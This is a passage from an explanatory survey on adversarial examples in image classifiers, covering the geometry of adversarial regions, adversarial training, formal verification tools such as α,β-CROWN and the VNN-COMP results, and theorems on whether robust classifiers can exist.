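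The counts have a flaw, though. When a perturbation pushed pixel values below 0 or above 1, Tramèr and colleagues clipped them back into range, which changed the perturbation's direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The region still seems to extend in many directions, but 44 is probably not a good measure of its dimension.

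### Five hundred photographs

Later in 2017, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues adapted the method to L∞ in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Their larger test showed how much the count can differ between images.

For four directions, their construction splits the pixel values at random into four equal groups. Each perturbation follows the sign of the gradient on three groups and opposes it on the fourth, with a different group opposed each time. Any two perturbations agree on two groups and disagree on the other two, so they are perpendicular. Each should raise the loss about half as much as a perturbation that follows every sign. With 100 directions, each perturbation follows the gradient's sign on only 55% of the pixel values and has about a tenth of the effect.

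They applied this to 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three versions of Inception v3, a large convolutional network. The budgets were 4, 10 and 16 brightness levels, and the search stopped at 100 directions per image. On the standard network, 30% of the images had more than 50 adversarial directions.

The second network had gone through adversarial training with a single-step attack. At budgets of 10 and 16, the search found no adversarial directions for about 80% of the images and 90 or more for most of the rest.

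An average would hide this variation between images. If 80% of images had no adversarial directions and 20% had 90 each, the average would be 18, which describes none of them. Robust accuracy also hides it, because it counts an image with one adversarial direction and an image with 90 as one failure each. A crude attack, or one that uses only a rough estimate of the gradient, is much more likely to succeed on the second image.

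Many of the 80% of images with a count of zero probably had adversarial examples that the count missed. The construction tests only directions that follow the gradient at the image itself. Single-step adversarial training had caused the loss to curve sharply very close to each image, so that gradient was a poor guide to the loss further out. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the network's error rate on 10,000 test images rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, with the same limit on the total change to each image.

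The third network was also trained on images perturbed to fool other, fixed networks. This made its gradients more informative, and only a small fraction of its images lay near a large adversarial region.

### Why most points near an adversarial example can be correct

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took an MNIST image of a 0 and used three attacks to make adversarial versions of it, one for each of the nine wrong labels. Around each version they drew 10,000 random points, changing every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial versions, the network correctly labelled a majority of the points 0. This seems to contradict the results above, including Tabacof and Valle's finding that adversarial images often keep their wrong label under noise.

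The two experiments differ in several ways that together explain most of the disagreement. One is the amount of noise. A change of up to 0.3 has a typical size of about 44 brightness levels, nearly twice the average distortion of 23 levels in Tabacof and Valle's convolutional network. Tabacof and Valle also asked how much noise it takes to drive every copy out of the region, which is a stricter test than checking what most copies do.

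The noise also wasn't centred on the adversarial image, because Cao and Gong kept all pixel values between 0 and 1. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so the noise could only brighten the black ones and darken the white ones.

Position probably matters most, because the attacks stop just past the boundary, where a point has many correctly classified neighbours even if the region is broad. Cao and Gong's data support this. They proposed a defence that labels an image by a majority vote over random points around it, and ordinary targeted versions of their strongest attacks then succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST. When they moved the adversarial examples further in the same direction, doubling the distortion, the success rate rose to as much as 64%, which suggests that deeper inside the region most neighbours often have the wrong label too.

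As with some of Tabacof and Valle's ImageNet images, a flat boundary makes it hard to explain why a clear majority of labels changed. The off-centre noise may be part of the reason, but the boundary probably also bends, so that the adversarial region narrows towards the image. Such a region can still contain many adversarial directions, just as a cone can extend in dozens of directions while filling only a small part of a cube around its tip.

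*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) studied the shape of these regions by searching for paths that connect images with the same predicted label without the label changing along the way. The searches succeeded, which suggests that each class region is one connected piece. If so, an image of a cat that a network labels "dog" may be in the same region as images of real dogs, rather than in a separate one. But a connected region can still have very thin parts, so we can infer little about its width from this result.

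The other line of work used local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, the data are locally two-dimensional. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reported that values measured inside the network were higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and proposed using them for detection. Athalye and colleagues replied that the detector failed on adversarial examples to which the network gave a confident wrong label, even when the attack didn't try to avoid detection. They questioned whether a high local dimension is typical of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. As with the majority vote, a property of examples near the boundary may not hold deeper in the region.

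### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues also made more detailed measurements, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused a misclassification, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. The optimiser kept every pixel value between 0 and 1, which avoids the clipping problem. They stopped at 50 directions to limit the computation, and the search reached 50 for all 100 images.

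The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The paper gives accuracies at several L2 distances for the first ten directions on ResNet-50. Converted into numbers of images, they show how many of the 100 the network misclassified within each distance:

| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
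|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.25 in the best direction was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify 98 images, and one of the same length in the tenth direction was enough for 89. Even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see.

A network with linear scores couldn't produce this result. With ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries separate the correct class from the others. An exact search of this kind would find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary, because every remaining direction would run parallel to all nine boundaries. Finding 50 close directions means that the boundaries bend, unless the search missed the true minimum by a wide margin.

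Paiton and colleagues also tested directions between the 50 by drawing 100 random combinations in each subspace and measuring the distance to the boundary along each one. The distances again grew smoothly as they added dimensions, with little variation between the axes. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between two axes than along them.

### Why this counts against isolated pockets

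The smooth growth in boundary distance that Paiton and colleagues measured fits a continuous boundary that stays close to the image throughout a large subspace. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, a search might still find 50 of them around an image, but a random direction between two pockets would usually miss both, and the boundary distance would change abruptly from one direction to the next. Paiton and colleagues conclude that this smooth growth contradicts both the isolated examples that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed and a later suggestion that sharp spikes in the boundary cause the errors.

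The subspace is large only compared with a single direction. Its fifty dimensions are 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, and the search chose them because the boundary was close in those directions, so the same region can be easy to hit from inside the subspace and almost impossible to hit with random noise.

The published distances cover only directions in which the boundary lay within the range of valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, that could be as few as 40% of the sampled directions. The method also finds where a direction crosses the boundary but does not measure how far the wrong label continues beyond it. The random perturbations on MNIST in 2017 are better evidence about the inside of a region, because they all had the same length and nearly all caused errors.

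The search is also greedy, meaning that it takes the best direction available at each step and never revises it. A different first choice might have left better options later. Each distance is therefore an upper bound, and a better search could find the boundary closer. The computation stopped at fifty directions, so there may be more adversarial directions than that.

For more than 95% of 500 MNIST test images, the search could not find 30 directions. Most MNIST pixel values are already at or near the limits of the valid range, and the adversarial examples mostly lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of that range. The broad regions around CIFAR-10 images may therefore not be typical of every dataset.

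### Where the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images, using ten adversarial directions for each. The principal curvatures at a point on a surface are the amounts it bends in the perpendicular directions where it bends most and least. Calculating them requires a smooth surface. The usual function makes a network piecewise linear, so the networks used a smooth one instead, which hardly affected accuracy.

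At every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. On the ordinary network, it bent away more often on average near the images. The boundary between an image and its adversarial examples was more curved than the boundary between two test images of different classes. It also curved much more within the adversarial subspace than within random subspaces.

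The square-root law works so well partly because it concerns random subspaces, where the boundary is close to flat. The boundary bends mostly in the directions that an attacker would choose.

### What adversarial training does to the boundary

Early measurements suggested that adversarial training barely moved the decision boundary. In the 2017 MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one were 0.63 apart on average along the adversarial direction, compared with 0.32 for two undefended networks. They suspected that the training mainly damaged the gradients that attacks rely on.

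Stronger forms of adversarial training have a much larger effect. In the table above, 98 of the 100 images had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.25 for the ordinary network, compared with 12 for the adversarially trained one. The second network was trained on perturbations of up to 0.5, but 28 images still had an adversarial example within that distance. The gap between the first and tenth directions also remained, so training moved the boundary outwards in many directions at once.

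Training also flattened the boundary, most strongly near the images. Both effects were much larger than the differences between the two network designs. The boundary distances varied less within each subspace after training.

On ResNet-50, the mix of wrong labels near each image also became more varied for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. On the larger network, this happened for only six classes, so the effect seems fairly weak.

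Moving the boundary outwards makes it harder to say what counts as an adversarial example. For the trained ResNet-50, perturbations became noticeable from about the twentieth direction. One altered ship, at a distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while an altered horse at 1.20 was still clearly a horse. So some of the later directions may lead to images whose true class is doubtful.

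The protection may not extend far beyond the training budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey images of clothing. A network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 75.26% at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2.

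### Does local geometry predict which images an attack will break?

On an ordinary network, nearly every image has an adversarial example at a very small distance, so there is almost nothing to predict. The distances vary more on adversarially trained networks. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, five of the 100 images had a boundary distance below 0.1, and for three the search found no error within 2.0 along the first direction. That is at least a twentyfold difference between images the network classified correctly.

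Such differences can't always be predicted from the slope at the image. Dividing the correct class's lead by that slope gives the distance to the boundary if the network is linear. But in the Inception test, the slope at most images pointed to no adversarial direction, even though a small random step often revealed one.

Durgule tested whether the geometry along an attack's path is a better guide. For each of three networks, one of them conventionally trained, he recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images. He measured how the loss rose, how consistent the gradient's direction was, and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

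The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by almost 60 percentage points. The curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks were almost equally robust. Durgule concludes that average loss doesn't reliably indicate robustness, but the comparison instead shows that little can be inferred about the geometry outside a budget from measurements made within it.

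At the first step, successive gradients of the network trained at 0.1 had an average cosine similarity of 0.758, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For the network trained at 0.2, the average was 0.198, and the similarity varied more between images. The network with less steady gradients was more robust, so steady gradients don't reliably indicate whether a network is robust.

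The step at which the label first changed separated the networks much better. On the conventionally trained network, the label usually changed at the first step, while on the network trained at 0.2, many images kept their label through all 20 steps. But this measure is close to the attack's own result, so it describes which images were misclassified more than it predicts which will be. Durgule also compared whole networks, all of one small design and on one dataset. It is still unknown whether curvature or the number of adversarial directions could rank images by vulnerability within a single network before anyone attacks them.

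## From 2016: exhaustive search with proofs

Gradient attacks can find failures around an image, but they can't show that none remain. From 2016, researchers developed methods that aim to settle the question completely for one set of inputs at a time. For an image x with true class y and a budget ε in L∞, verification asks whether

score_y(x′) − score_j(x′) > 0

for every other class j and every input x′ within ε of x. A verifier should return either a proof that this holds or a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that breaks it. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof for a set that contains a failure. It is complete if it always reaches an answer when it has enough time.

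### Searching a region layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) proposed an early method that aimed for such a guarantee. The user chooses a region around the image and a set of small changes, called manipulations, such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed amount. The search applies every manipulation to the image, then to each result, and continues until the steps leave the region. If the network labels any of these results differently from the original image, the search has found a failure.

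Such a search could miss failures between the points it visits, so Huang and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it misses none. The search must try every manipulation at every point, the boxes spanned by the steps must cover the whole region, and the steps must be so small that checking a step's two ends would reveal any label change inside its box. For 8-bit images, changing one value by one brightness level at a time would be small enough, because no image lies between the two ends. But the ball around a single photograph contains far too many images to search this way.

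To make the search more practical, Huang and colleagues moved it into the network's hidden layers. Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the search changes some of these instead of the pixels. The search derives each layer's region and step sizes from those of the layer before, so that one step in a layer becomes several finer steps in the next. Much of this derivation uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver also looks for an image that would produce the changed activations, and the search discards changes for which none exists.

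A small network with two inputs shows why the finer steps matter. The network classified points as above or below a curve with more than 99% accuracy. The search first tested a grid of nine points centered on (3.59, 1.11), lowering each input by 1, leaving it unchanged or raising it by 1. All nine points got the same label, even though the region contained points with the other label. The search found one of those points when it moved to two neurons in the first hidden layer and took finer steps.

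For image networks, Huang and colleagues had to give up much of the guarantee. They split the activations into groups and assumed the groups could be treated independently, so three groups of ten two-way choices need about 3,000 tests instead of a billion. They changed only some of the activations. They also loosened the rule for refining steps, because the exact rule made the steps too small to be practical. On one MNIST network, the tool could check every layer and report an image as safe when the tool changed up to 40 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer, or about 0.2%. This is far from a proof about every image within a pixel budget.

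The tool was more useful for finding failures. When allowed to change up to 450 activations, it found adversarial examples for 98% of 500 MNIST images. It also found an altered street sign that VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, labelled a bird house.

### A game over image features

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced a search that needs only the network's outputs. It begins with SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive spots in an image and gives each one a position, a size and a strength. The search uses these to estimate which pixels are important to people looking at the image.

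Wicker and colleagues then describe the search as a game for two players. The first player picks a distinctive spot. The second picks pixels around it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. The players repeat this until the network returns the wrong label they are aiming for or the change to the image exceeds the budget. A smaller change earns a larger reward, so if the players cooperate perfectly, they find the closest adversarial example the allowed moves can reach.

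The program learns to play using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many trial games and spends more time on opening moves that have led to good results. Wicker and colleagues proved that the search converges to the best strategy. If the best strategy finds no adversarial example, none exists among the images that the moves can produce.

However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 allowed one minute per image. If the search finds nothing in that time, we know little more than after a failed gradient attack. The search also set each changed pixel value to its maximum or minimum, so even a completed search would miss failures that need subtler changes.

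### Exact solvers for ReLU networks

Other researchers avoided discrete steps by using the structure of the network itself. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If we know whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the lowest score in the set exactly. The difficulty is the number of combinations, because if the inputs to 30 ReLUs could each be positive or negative, there may be 2^30 cases, or about a billion.

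Mixed-integer programming handles these cases by giving each undecided ReLU a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output r then has to satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a is 1, these conditions force r to equal z, and when a is 0, they force r to be 0. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switch settings and rule out many combinations at once.

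Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, instead extends the simplex method for linear programming to handle ReLUs directly. According to Huang and colleagues, it is complete and covers continuous regions without breaking them into steps, but its first demonstrations were on networks with 300 ReLUs. Their own MNIST network had 630,016, and they doubted that a method that encodes the whole network at once could scale that far. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of mixed-integer programming.

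### A proof by hand

We can verify a very small network without a computer. Suppose it has two inputs, and the correct class leads by

s = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The label is correct as long as s is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs return 0 and s is 0.3. Each coordinate may change by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest approach is to calculate the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.2. In the worst case, s is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This doesn't settle whether s can be negative, because it assumes that both ReLUs can reach 0.2 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

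Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the contradiction. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns at most 0.2, so s is at least 0.1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same bound holds by symmetry. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the network makes no mistakes in the set.

With 0.15 in place of 0.3, each half gives a lower bound of −0.05. A negative bound doesn't prove a failure, so we have to test an actual input. At (0.6, 0.4), s is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so this input is a real counterexample.

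### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Calculating ranges layer by layer, as in the first attempt, is the simplest form of bound propagation. It is fast and sound, but it doesn't account for how the quantities depend on one another. Stronger versions do, by using straight lines as bounds instead of single numbers. Let z = x₁ − x₂. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1, and ReLU(−z) never rises above −0.5z + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels z and leaves 0.2, which shows without any splitting that s is at least 0.1 in the original example.

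In this example, the lines happen to touch the ReLUs exactly where the score is lowest. In larger networks they usually leave gaps, and the resulting bounds may be too loose to prove anything (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). Most leading verifiers therefore combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds fail. If the lower bound is positive, that part of the problem is finished. If it is negative, the verifier tests the input that gives that bound. If the network misclassifies this input, the whole search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits that part again, either by dividing the input set or by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU separately.

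Fukuda and colleagues work through a small case in which the first bound, −2.7, is a false alarm. The verifier splits the problem in two and gets bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, which are also false alarms. It then splits both parts again. Two of the four new parts have positive bounds, one has a bound of −0.75 and needs more splitting, and the last has a bound of −2 and contains a real counterexample.

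In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every level of splitting, so the order in which a verifier examines them matters. Fukuda and colleagues' method first examines the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how negative the bound is and how often the verifier has already split that part. In their small example, it skips two of the seven calculations. On 552 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. The method saves time by reaching counterexamples early, but a verifier still has to deal with every part to prove that a set contains no failures.

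A split also helps only if the bound calculation uses it. Suppose a program splits our example at x₁ ≥ x₂ but still bounds each ReLU separately over the full square. Both ReLUs can still appear to reach 0.2, so the bound stays at −0.1. β-CROWN solves this by including the split condition in the calculation with an adjustable weight, β, which it tunes to make the bound as tight as possible. Graphics processors can also bound many parts at once. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes two other ways to keep the search manageable: tightening the bounds after each split and discarding parts that no input can reach.

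### Checking attacks against exact distances

A complete verifier can also measure the boundary distance by testing one budget after another. With the constant at 0.15, our small network is safe if each input moves by at most 0.05 and unsafe at 0.1, so the distance is between those two values. Each further test halves the interval, and the estimate converges to 0.075.

This gives a standard for judging attacks. The fast gradient sign method fails on this network if it starts at (0.5, 0.5). Both ReLUs receive zero there, and common software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. PGD starts from a random point and would almost certainly reach a corner such as (0.6, 0.4), where it would find a failure, but at a distance a third larger than the true minimum. In general, an attack can only give an upper limit on the boundary distance, while a proof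 gives a lower limit, so when the two are equal, no attack can find a closer failure.

On real networks, it is harder to tell how much an attack misses because the exact answer is usually unknown. One solution is to use test problems with counterexamples deliberately hidden in them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 50 such problems, whose counterexamples are difficult for attacks such as PGD to find. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on β-CROWN, found a counterexample in all 50. This is decent evidence that a verifier can find failures that ordinary attacks tend to miss, although the α,β-CROWN team also designed the problems.

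### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition is the best guide to the state of the field. Each tool gets a network, a set of inputs and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on up to 3,618 problems in 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Two researchers built the second-place tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding program.

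Verification has become much faster on a set of problems involving 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Early verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Image networks remain much harder. These are α,β-CROWN's results on three of the 2025 sets:

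| Problems | Parameters per network | Input values | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The organisers of these two sets removed images that simple bound propagation could already verify, so the share of solved problems would be higher on a random sample of images.

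A network's operations can be an obstacle as well as its size. The competition's two image-classifying transformers, a newer type of network with more complicated operations than ReLUs, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and set the budget at only 1/255. The 2026 problems also include a much larger network, VGG16. There are only 18 problems for it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values.

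A longer time limit helps, but it doesn't remove the unsolved cases. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six convolutional networks that had gone through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify as well as more robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Unsolved |
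|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. Run one after another, those 2,994 would take almost 35 days. They also leave it unclear which network is better, because at 2/255 the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one.

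Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. At 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy is about 30 percentage points below the average for the adversarially trained networks that Bunzel examined. Its proved robust accuracy is about 18 points below their average robust accuracy, but that average was measured with attacks, which may have missed some adversarial examples.

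### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the chosen set of inputs. Our first small network is provably correct when each input moves by at most 0.1, but it fails once the inputs move apart by more than 0.15 each. Similarly, a proof for one photograph at 2/255 doesn't cover the same photograph at 3/255, or a new photograph of the same object. Proofs for thousands of test images support an estimate for similar images, but they don't guarantee the result for any particular new image.

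A counterexample shows that the set contains at least one failure, but not how many there are or how much space they fill. Researchers developed separate methods for counting and listing failures.

The proof also may not hold for the program people run. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that caused an error on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to lie exactly within the input set but allow a tiny discrepancy in the network's output. A counterexample that relies on this allowance still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that can't fully settle such cases.

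Verifiers can also have bugs. All 50 of the planted problems contained a failure, but one other tool claimed to have proved that 12 of them had none, and another claimed this for 18. Kaulen and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to supply a proof with each such claim.

The most important assumption, which lies outside the mathematics, is that people would give everything in the region the same class as the original. Huang and colleagues list it as their first assumption. A verifier proves that the network's label stays the same, which is only desirable if the true class does too. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the assumption is sometimes false for MNIST at a budget of 0.3, using altered digits that human judges assigned to a different class. A proof that a network keeps its original label throughout the ball around one of the original digits would also prove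 that it misclassifies the altered digit.

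## From 2018: whether such regions are unavoidable

By 2018, researchers had found adversarial examples close to ordinary images for networks of very different designs, and new attacks had broken most of the proposed defences. Several groups asked whether any classifier could avoid such examples. They studied the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, because an answer based on geometry would apply to every classifier, regardless of how it works.

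### Almost every point lies near any large set

The proofs rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set contains at least half of all the points, almost all the remaining points lie very close to it, whatever the set's shape.

For example, adding a strip 0.1 wide just south of the equator to the northern half of an ordinary globe with radius 1 increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same strip increases the share to almost 99%, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, any other set that covers half of the sphere grows at least as much when it expands by the same distance.

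To define this in general, let A_ε be the set of all points within distance ε of a set A, and let μ(A) be the probability that a random point falls in A. The concentration function is

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_ε), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

α(ε) is the largest share of points that can be more than ε away from a set containing half of all points. In the example with 500 dimensions, α(0.1) is about 0.013. For smaller sets, ε must be larger before almost all points are within ε of the set, but in high dimensions the increase is often modest.

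### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a problem where the true class of every point is known. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

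They then attacked it with PGD, moving each point only along its own sphere so that its true class couldn't change. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were an average L2 distance of 0.18 away. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors also lay on the sphere, which contradicts the theory that adversarial examples always lie outside the data distribution. The same attack found no errors with 10 to 90 dimensions, and with 100 it found them at an average distance of about 0.7.

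Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this problem. If it misclassifies a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. It rises only to 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, and to 0.41 for one in 10²⁰. A classifier reaches the limit by gathering all its errors in one cap around a pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator.

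In 60 trained networks of three designs, the distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. So these networks had adversarial examples because they made errors at all, not because their decision boundaries were unusually bad.

The limit doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one exists here. One of the three designs could only learn boundaries shaped like ellipsoids, and with 50 million training points it separated the spheres perfectly. With one million, the same design made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a method that produces a robust classifier for this problem.

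The limit also falls far short of explaining the results on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore be much more robust on real digits without making fewer ordinary errors.

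### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers perfect classifiers. They treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and considered any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random image of that class, the chance that the classifier either mislabels it or gives another label somewhere within an L2 distance ε is at least

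1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this version, which corrects a misprint in the original theorem. U is the highest value of the class's probability density. It is 1 if the class's images fill the cube evenly, and at least 1,000 if they all lie within a thousandth of the cube's volume.

The proof uses concentration of measure. Points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so all but a tiny volume of it lies within ε of one. Only images in that tiny volume are safe. The class's probability there is at most U times the volume, which gives the second term of the formula.

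With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. In a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 1 changes each value by less than five brightness levels on average. But a class with U = 1 consists of pure static, and a classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to that class mislabels at least half of its images without any attack. If a perfect classifier instead divides the cube equally among ten classes, U is at least 10 and the bound is at most 93%.

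If a classifier is perfect, the other label it gives the altered image is correct, so the theorem shows only that the classes themselves lie close together.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in L∞, the formula gives a negative number even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly attain the bound in L∞, so a better proof could not improve it much.

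Shafahi and colleagues also questioned whether dimension is the real cause. They proved that replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions but leaves the best possible robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Ordinary training still produced much less robust networks on the enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 networks were also far more vulnerable than networks for 56-by-56 MNIST digits, although both have about 3,100 input values. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

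### Classes that occupy almost no volume

The bound is useful only if U isn't enormous. If a class of CIFAR-10 images fits into a box half as wide as the cube in every dimension, the box has 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. The bound then stays below zero until ε reaches about 26. A perturbation of that size changes each value by roughly 120 brightness levels on average and could replace the picture entirely.

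Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set of small volume. If some classifier misclassifies an input within ε of at most a share δ of the images, the volume of that set is at most C·exp(−nε), where C doesn't depend on ε. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is strongest for distributions that are spread out evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" instead.

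Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the sets are also well separated, meaning that few images of any class lie within 2ε of another class's set. In one of their examples, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole of a sphere and the other spreads evenly over the rest. In high dimensions, concentration of measure helps by placing nearly all of the second class close to the equator, far from the first, so a flat boundary can separate them robustly.

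This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the classes are not too localised. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise photographs robustly, which suggests that real classes are localised. But their proof gives no general method for building the classifier.

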